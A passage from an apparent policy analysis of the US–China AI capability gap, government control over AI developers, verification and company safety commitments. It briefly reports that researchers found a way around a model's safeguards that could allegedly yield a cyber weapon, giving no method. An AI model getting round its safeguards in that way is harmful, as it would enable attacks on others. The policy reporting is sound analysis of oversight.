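| Points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 to 12 points, December 2026 |
| Score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Best open-weight models | 8 points, or 4 months, on average in 2026 |
| Length of tasks completed | Best open-weight models | 4.4 months, September 2026 |
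| Ability in cybersecurity | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, November 2026 |
| US government tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months, April 2026 |

Raschka calculates the first figure by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot introduced Kimi on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November.

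Kimi's lag can be measured in three ways. It was 52 days behind when Moonshot introduced it and 64 days behind when the weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The last figure rises by one every day until a better open-weight model replaces Kimi, then drops suddenly.

Differences in score are simpler to calculate but harder to interpret. EconoTimes puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 46 or 47 points on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, and the leading closed models 11 to 12 points higher. In late October, the South Korean report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) had put the difference at three points. Newer American models could explain some of the increase. Raschka also warns that the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions, and used the Progress Index for that reason.

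Percentages are a worse measure of the gap because they depend on the scale used. Kimi trails the leader by about 8 percent on the Progress Index and by about 20 percent on the Intelligence Index. Headlines about a shrinking percentage therefore mean little unless they keep to one scale. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October.

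Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests, and Epoch compares the average gap of 8 points to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The task-length figure comes from Mozilla's analysis of data from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, this was about 12 hours.

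Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A 4.4-month lag for open-weight models therefore means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model should be able to handle tasks of about seven hours.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models on a set of benchmarks. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. One test measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

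CAISI is part of the American government, which has a stake in the result. When CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, published an announcement quoting Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as concluding that "American AI dominates". British participation makes the finding on Kimi K3 more credible, although China may see little difference between the American government and one of its closest allies. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry analyses Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and also finds a larger gap in this field than most general tests show.

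### Why the measures disagree

Estimates of the same model's lag behind the frontier can differ greatly. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, puts it 2.2 months behind.

The choice of tests probably explains much of this. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, so that the model recalls answers instead of working them out. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Public tests therefore seem to favor open models more than closed ones, either because questions leak or because open-weight developers tune their models for well-known benchmarks.

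Old tests can also hide a gap, because once two models score near the maximum, a test can't show how much better one is at harder tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared models on the benchmarks of their own period, scaling scores so that the best result on each was 100. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 averaged 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were within two points of each other in the mid-90s.

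Some Chinese developers also train on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to describe increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. Distillation may narrow the gap more on some tests than on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. American models refuse many requests for attack code, so they would provide fewer examples of it to learn from.

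Public scores leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier in private. If Anthropic had finished Claude Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been five months behind when its weights came out, instead of two. Chinese companies may also have better models than they publish. If one of them kept its best model closed, an open-weight comparison would omit that model.

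Most of these measures also leave out price. Mozilla found that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points but cost 60 percent as much. A user with the same budget could give the cheaper model more attempts, which might make up some of the difference. But a lower price per word does not always mean a lower cost per task, because some models write much more than others before answering.

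The most relevant measure for an agreement depends on what the governments fear. If they fear cyberattacks, the six- or seven-month lag in hacking is more relevant than the three-month lag on a general index. If they fear AI systems that work for long periods without supervision, task length is more useful.

### How quickly followers arrive

A fixed level of capability spreads quickly. Anthropic was the first to reach a score of 323 on the Progress Index with a public model, on 9 June 2026. Moonshot passed that score in October, and Amazon reached it on 1 December. Within six months, at least three companies had models at that level, and two of them had published the weights. By comparison, New START took about a year to negotiate, and SALT I took two and a half. Unless negotiators worked much faster, more developers would probably pass any fixed limit before the agreement was ready.

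Most sources agree that followers are months behind, but they disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that it fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Raschka's figures for major releases show no steady decline: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

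Extending a short trend can be misleading. In *Prediction*, Dborin showed that the June trend in the Intelligence Index pointed to parity between open and closed models on 3 December 2026. Dborin also averaged the lag over 18 tests and found that it was steady at just under five months. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 93 days behind by Raschka's measure.

Government policy can also change how quickly the gap narrows. In July, analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought Moonshot could narrow the gap within weeks. Expectations had changed by late November, after Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder and the United States had begun, on 19 November, to require licences meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

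The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of the new safeguards against distillation. The model might not appear until 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could be nine months. This is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's results do not yet show such a slowdown.

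### What the gap does to bargaining

The United States has a reason to see restraint as a sacrifice, because it would lose its lead if both countries stopped at an equal level of capability. If both stopped at their current levels, China would stay behind, perhaps permanently, and would have the same objection that the Soviet Union had to a missile freeze in 1964. These positions are hard to reconcile if the governments care about relative gains, since any terms that narrow the gap help China at the United States' expense.

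The size of the lead also matters. A leader gains little from the restraint of a follower that is far behind, as the United States found when it alone had the atomic bomb. It gains more when the follower is close, but it also has a stronger reason to hurry. Samm Sacks, a China specialist quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), calls the present gap "narrow and fragile".

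Distillation may make restraint less risky for the leader than the measured lag suggests. If Chinese developers learn partly from new American models, an American pause would also deprive them of better answers to train on, and they would have to make more of the progress themselves with much less computing power. So although Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in December, Moonshot might need more than three months of a pause to overtake Anthropic.

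#### When each side misjudges the gap

Uncertainty about the gap can prevent a deal that both sides would otherwise accept. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 1, and that racing reduces each side's expected benefit by c, which includes the risk of a disaster. If both governments think the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning, the United States will accept any deal worth at least 0.9 − c to it, and China will accept any deal worth at least 0.1 − c. These minimums add up to less than 1, so some division of the benefits will satisfy both.

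Suppose that the United States still puts its own chance at 90 percent, but China puts its own at 40 percent. Together they demand 1.3 − 2c, so no division will satisfy both unless c is at least 0.15. Agreement on the size of the gap or a strong enough shared fear of disaster would remove this obstacle. The example assumes that the governments can divide the benefits of AI as they like, which would be difficult in practice.

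Both governments could easily misjudge the gap. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. ChinaTalk argues in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about who rents it, and hopes the government has a credible secret estimate.

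Public statements are no more reliable, because each side has reasons to exaggerate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the China specialist Chris McGuire says Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, and contrasts this with the British and American test results. Such a claim helps a company attract customers and investors, just as Lutnick's department benefits from saying that American AI dominates. A government could easily choose whichever estimate made waiting look attractive.

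#### The lead as leverage

The opposing view is that a lead makes agreement more likely because it gives the United States something to offer. China's main shortage is chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Council uses this estimate to argue against selling the chips, but the estimate also shows how much Washington could offer in return for limits on Chinese development and access for inspectors.

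The problems at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that this leverage is real. It helps an agreement only if Washington is willing to relax the restrictions and China believes that it will. A government that sees the lead itself as the goal would not trade it for any concession. Large exports would also narrow the gap, so the United States would lose some of its leverage each time it used it.

US pressure may also make China less dependent on American technology. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said the tighter restrictions were limiting China's access to chips in the short term but giving Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development.

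Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The American lead in chips should therefore be a useful bargaining asset for at least two more years. The lead in models is less dependable, because a single Chinese release can cut it by months.

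## Whether Washington and Beijing can bind their own developers

If Washington offered chips in return for limits on Chinese AI, both governments would be making promises about companies they mostly do not own. Andrade expects such promises to be easier to keep when there are few developers. In 2026 the American government forced one frontier developer to withdraw two models, persuaded another to restrict a launch, and fought the first developer in court over military uses of its AI. China has had compulsory rules for AI companies for several years, but wrote the early ones mainly to control information online.

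### What a president can promise

An American president can make an international agreement in several ways. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement does not, although presidents sometimes ask both houses of Congress to approve one, as Richard Nixon did with the SALT I limits on missile launchers. A president can make a political commitment without anyone's approval, and the next president can drop it the same way.

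None of these normally gives the government new powers over companies. Congress has to pass an implementing statute to do that, which can take much longer. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that opened American chemical plants to international inspectors until October 1998. Under that law, officials must seek a warrant if a company refuses to admit inspectors, and the president may block an inspection that could threaten national security. An agreement that sent foreign inspectors into private data centres would probably need a similar law. China might well object if that law also let the president block inspections on national security grounds.

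Congress has not given any agency the power to license frontier models. The Trump administration has therefore relied on laws written for other purposes.

### Two models withdrawn within hours

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

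Commerce did this with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence and takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

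The order followed a private complaint from Amazon. Its researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and its chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the letter came about 24 hours after the discovery. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

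Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July. In return, DW reports, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. An emergency order gave the government continuing influence over one developer's later releases without any new law.

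The legal basis was shaky, however. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who prompts Fable receives only an answer, not the model's parameters or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

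Commerce could reply that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities through its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the same rules exempt compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

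An agreement to limit AI development would require power over how companies train models and use them internally. The letter only restricted who could use two finished models. It did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using them or the company from training their successors. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, warns that companies often use their most capable models internally long before releasing them, and never release some.

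### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set out a much lighter approach. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

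Officials disagreed even about these terms. Trump withdrew an earlier version on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hinder American companies competing with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). That draft would have asked for up to 90 days of access. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

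Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies received access on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company agreed because this was the best way to get a wider release within weeks, but that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

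Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, and explains why in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licence, but the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. A company deciding whether to refuse must also consider what happened to Anthropic.

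The White House disputes this. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that an official told CNBC the White House does not approve releases. The Center for American Progress is also an open critic of the president. Still, OpenAI's own account supports the central point, because the company changed its launch at the government's request although no law required it to.

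Informal control of this kind works best with few developers, because officials can privately settle launch terms with three or four companies but could hardly do so with hundreds. It also leaves a large gap because the US safety review excludes open-weight models, as クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) reports. Nobody can withdraw those models once they are released.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

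The government can also pressure a company by refusing to buy from it. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before his deadline.

Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

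The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one in March, finding that the government had skipped required procedures and appeared to be punishing Anthropic for criticising it (JURIST, *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI*, 2026). She ruled in August that this designation was unlawful. In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

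| Method | Effect on the developer | What it left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Anthropic withdrew two models within hours, one of them from all users for 18 days | Training, and use by the company's American staff |
| Request to restrict a launch | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies for nearly two weeks | Training, and open-weight models |
| Supply-chain designation | Anthropic lost defence work but did not accept the Pentagon's terms | Sales unrelated to defence |

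The difference between the first and last rows suggests that legal control over a company's product matters more than government contracts. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business and had not given way after seven months. But the Pentagon was trying to remove a company's limits on AI, while an international agreement would add some. Companies might resist less if they supported a rule's purpose, as Anthropic does in principle. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

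### Courts, Congress, lobbyists and the next president

A president who used emergency powers to carry out an AI agreement would face legal challenges. Companies could argue that publishing a model or its answers is speech, which the First Amendment protects. Legion LegalTech also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers. A court could therefore put the United States in breach of a promise its president intended to keep, and Beijing might not believe the breach was involuntary.

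Congress could remove much of this risk by passing a law. Rasser wants one that creates an independent review agency and a separate power to act on its findings. The remedies would range from required repairs to temporary restrictions on a dangerous model, with time limits, written reasons and a right of appeal to the courts. By August, members of Congress had introduced several bills on frontier AI, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. These bills mostly concern dangerous models at home, so they might not give a president the power to enforce a negotiated limit on training.

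The small number of companies also makes lobbying easier. If a president can summon every important chief executive, each of them can probably reach the cabinet too. Amazon invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and its private report was enough to prompt the June order. In Rasser's view, decisions made this way depend too much on which executives have direct access to a minister. During negotiations with China, the same executives could press for exemptions or warn that a limit would let their foreign rivals win. Trump's reported reason for withdrawing the May draft shows that the second argument can persuade him.

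American policy may also change with each election. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI, and in May 2025 his administration rescinded a rule that would have placed some models' parameters under export control. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, says that the channel opened by the first official American-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not survive the change of president. An AI agreement that depended only on Trump's orders could lapse when his term ends in January 2029.

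### What Beijing controls

Unlike the United States, China has a compulsory system. Companies must register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data. The Asia Society describes registration as the main form of clearance for these services. Developers of large language models must also undergo security assessments.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, considers China's AI rules the most extensive in the world. Regulators combine registration and testing with technical standards written by experts from companies, universities and government. They have extended the system from political content to the labelling of AI-generated material, companion chatbots and, more recently, AI agents. Sheehan thinks they did this without dramatically slowing innovation, which suggests that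 a country can regulate AI without falling behind. However, a limit on model capabilities would probably burden developers much more than labelling rules do.

National standards have begun to cover the risks an agreement might address. In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks and discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Asia Society suggests it as a starting point for technical talks. The framework gives negotiators a list of dangers that Beijing already recognises, but agreeing on the level of danger at which a company must stop would be harder.

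The Communist Party's influence strengthens China's formal rules. The head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department, and Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, has influence over the commission that supervises the agency. The party also has committees inside many companies. Beijing has shown that it can stop a major company when its leaders decide to. In November 2020, regulators halted the public share sale of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin.

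Other agencies control some of what developers need. The industry ministry and the body that supervises state-owned companies influence the rules on buying foreign AI chips for state systems. The commerce ministry controls exports. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has become involved when AI companies restructure overseas. These powers could affect training more directly than registration does, because a company needs chips and money before it has a service to register.

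Registration has the same weakness as the American review. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop models without offering such a service. A company could therefore train a more dangerous model for internal research without being subject to the rules.

### Where Beijing's control weakens

Beijing splits authority over AI among many agencies. The CAC monitors information, the industry ministry promotes industry, and the ministries of public security and state security handle different threats. The armed forces have their own science commission and local teams that look for useful commercial technology. The Asia Society concludes that no agency both specialises in frontier risks and has authority over all of these areas. Officials responsible for growth or military power might therefore resist a safety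 limit that the CAC supported.

Companies can resist too. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023, is meant to open up the data that large technology companies keep to themselves. The companies reportedly resisted its early attempts to list what they held. Beijing could have similar trouble getting a complete inventory of chips and training runs, although a direct instruction from Xi would carry more weight than a new agency's request.

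Local governments are another possible obstacle. Beijing rewards their leaders for growth and investment, and a successful AI company or data centre brings both. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The small number of frontier developers should help, because central inspectors could watch a few dozen AI companies much more easily than thousands of factories. However, a low limit on chips would again give them many more sites to cover.

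A more basic problem is that nobody in China can independently enforce a promise against the national leadership. Regulators answer to the party and often enforce rules in campaigns, strictly at some times and selectively at others. Xi can therefore stop a company quickly or quietly excuse it. An American president can also choose not to enforce a rule, but judges, Congress and journalists have more opportunity to object.

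Neither government can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights. Commerce could shut down Fable 5 because the only working copies were on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. Beijing could not do the same to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, because other people already have copies. It could forbid Moonshot to publish the next version, but would give up some of the foreign users and influence that open models have brought Chinese companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, although the United States could regulate its own developers better, as China does. An agreement would therefore need both governments to act before developers publish weights.

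### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society says both governments face an "expertise-authority gap". Those who know how to evaluate frontier models often have no power to act on the results, while those with the power often lack the knowledge. The table simplifies the Society's account of who does what.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
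| Controlling releases | No settled owner | The CAC, for public services |
| Assessing cyber threats | The NSA and other security agencies | The ministries of state security and public security |
| Managing industry and chips | The Commerce Department | The planning agency and the industry ministry |
| Negotiating with the other side | The Treasury and the State Department | The foreign and commerce ministries |

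In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but it works through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a release. According to Rasser, it has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. It is also subject to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new leader after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the new executive order.

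The June shutdown was a clear example of the gap. The Commerce Department had the authority to act and houses CAISI, but its decision followed a company's private report. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. No independent body had publicly confirmed the reported danger before the models went offline.

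China's closest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and institutes that does not test models itself. Some of its members do test models, but they cannot set national security policy and do not seem to work as closely with developers as CAISI does. The foreign ministry can speak for China abroad but lacks the rank to direct the agencies that manage AI. American negotiators could therefore reach an understanding with people who cannot carry it out.

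The two governments agreed to a new AI dialogue after the May 2026 summit in Beijing. The Asia Society expects the dialogue to move slowly, because leaders can open a channel without having the staff to make it useful. It suggests starting with narrow subjects, such as biological and nuclear misuse, where neither government wants dangerous knowledge to reach others. The US Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so the United States already has some relevant experience.

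The briefing does not claim that bureaucracy matters more than mistrust, and the history of the INF Treaty supports that caution. The Pentagon's inspection agency for the treaty started small but carried out many inspections in its first weeks, which suggests that institutions can grow quickly once leaders have agreed on what they want. But the governments of the 1980s already employed many of the people who understood missiles, whereas most people who understand frontier AI work for a handful of developers. A government therefore has few firms to supervise, but it depends on those firms for advice about how to supervise them.

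### Proving restraint to a rival

A government that can stop a company may still be unable to prove that it has done so. On 12 June, Anthropic's customers could see at once that the two models were gone, but not whether Anthropic was still using them internally or training new ones. An agreement to limit development would depend on verifying that internal activity.

American secrecy would add to the difficulty, because China could not check whether American companies were obeying rules it had never seen. Commerce's letter was confidential and the NSA's threshold is classified. The White House finalised its review framework in August but had not published it by October, when Conner listed the questions it left open.

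One open question is whether developers may still share their models with foreign governments. If not, an American company would need Washington's permission before submitting a model to international inspectors. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a partial remedy, in which officials would keep the tests secret but publish the capability or computing thresholds that trigger a review. Chip export rules already use public measures such as processor speed.

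Even so, outsiders can learn a lot about American companies. Bloomberg published the Commerce letter four days after Anthropic received it. OpenAI objected publicly to the restrictions on GPT-5.6, and Judge Lin explained her August decision in 59 pages. Chinese officials could read all of this. American officials have fewer such sources in China, where companies send registration files to the CAC and have strong reasons not to contradict the government. Beijing may therefore find it easier than Washington to stop a developer but harder to show that it has done so. If so, the United States would need more intrusive inspections in China than China would need in the United States, and China would have more reason to fear what the inspectors might learn.

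Domestic control also helps only against companies that hide training runs from their own government. If the government ordered the run, its regulator would be part of the deception and would offer a rival no protection. The more firmly Beijing directs its developers, the more likely it is that any secret Chinese project has official approval. American regulators would likewise not protect China from a secret project that the Pentagon wanted.

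Sheehan accepts that trust is unrealistic and thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes that each country make its own AI safer while the two exchange testing methods and explain their rules. By talking, each government could learn whether the other's officials understood a risk and had prepared for it, but not whether they would keep a promise. He also rejects trading chips for safety measures, because a government that acted only to please another would do the work half-heartedly. That objection is stronger for safety testing, which requires judgement and effort, than for a limit on computing power, which inspectors could check regardless of the government's motives.

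Both countries have admitted outside inspectors to important civilian industries. The OPCW inspects chemical plants in the United States, and the IAEA inspects some civilian nuclear facilities in China. In each case, the host government first gave the inspectors legal access and an official body to work with. Neither government has done so for frontier AI.

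## Companies as signatories of safety commitments

Neither government fully controls its developers, so under some proposals the companies would promise restraint themselves. A company cannot normally join a treaty, because treaties are agreements between states or international organisations. A treaty usually binds a company only through the national law that implements it.

A company can make safety commitments directly. The simplest is a public pledge, which outsiders can rarely enforce, although a regulator may treat breaking one as deceiving customers. A code of practice is also voluntary, but a regulator accepts following it as a way to show compliance with a law. A contract can go further by letting another party take disputes to arbitrators. More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce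 most foreign arbitration awards. An American and a Chinese developer could therefore, in principle, sign a safety contract enforceable in both countries. But the contract might break competition law if it limited how fast competitors could release products.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

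*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced in AGORA, 2024) required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

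This promise leaves the company a lot of discretion. The company sets its own thresholds, though it should consult others, such as its home government. It also judges whether a model has crossed them, and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer a few months behind could therefore argue that the commitments do not apply to its models.

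The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list of signatories in February 2025, and by December 2025 there were 20. The four new signatories were Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had not signed.

### China's parallel commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared this text with the Seoul commitments and concluded from their shared wording that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one. Zhipu had been the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, although the organisers had approached others.

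| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external attempts to make models misbehave (red-teaming) | Red-teaming to identify severe threats |
| Transparency | Public reports on abilities and limitations | Similar |
| Internal organisation | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | Structures within the company to promote security |
| Security | Protection of unreleased models against outsiders and insiders | More comprehensive rules for data and critical infrastructure |
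| Open-source projects | No separate clause | A specific clause on safety measures |
| Research and public benefit | Research on risks, and use of AI on global problems | Similar |
| Intolerable risks | Thresholds, and a promise to stop if a company cannot stay below them | No comparable focus on red lines |

The last row shows the difference that matters most for an agreement to limit development. Developers in both countries have accepted testing and disclosure, but most Chinese developers have not publicly promised to stop at a red line. Singer suggests that Beijing may have considered red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

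The Chinese pledge has closer links to the state. A think tank under the industry ministry announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work on it. The alliance's earlier recommendations and pledge became a foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A pledge by Chinese companies may therefore be a better guide to future regulation than to what the companies would do voluntarily.

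### Whether companies kept their promises

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu).

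The 12 published policies also differ in content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of them include each of several elements.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
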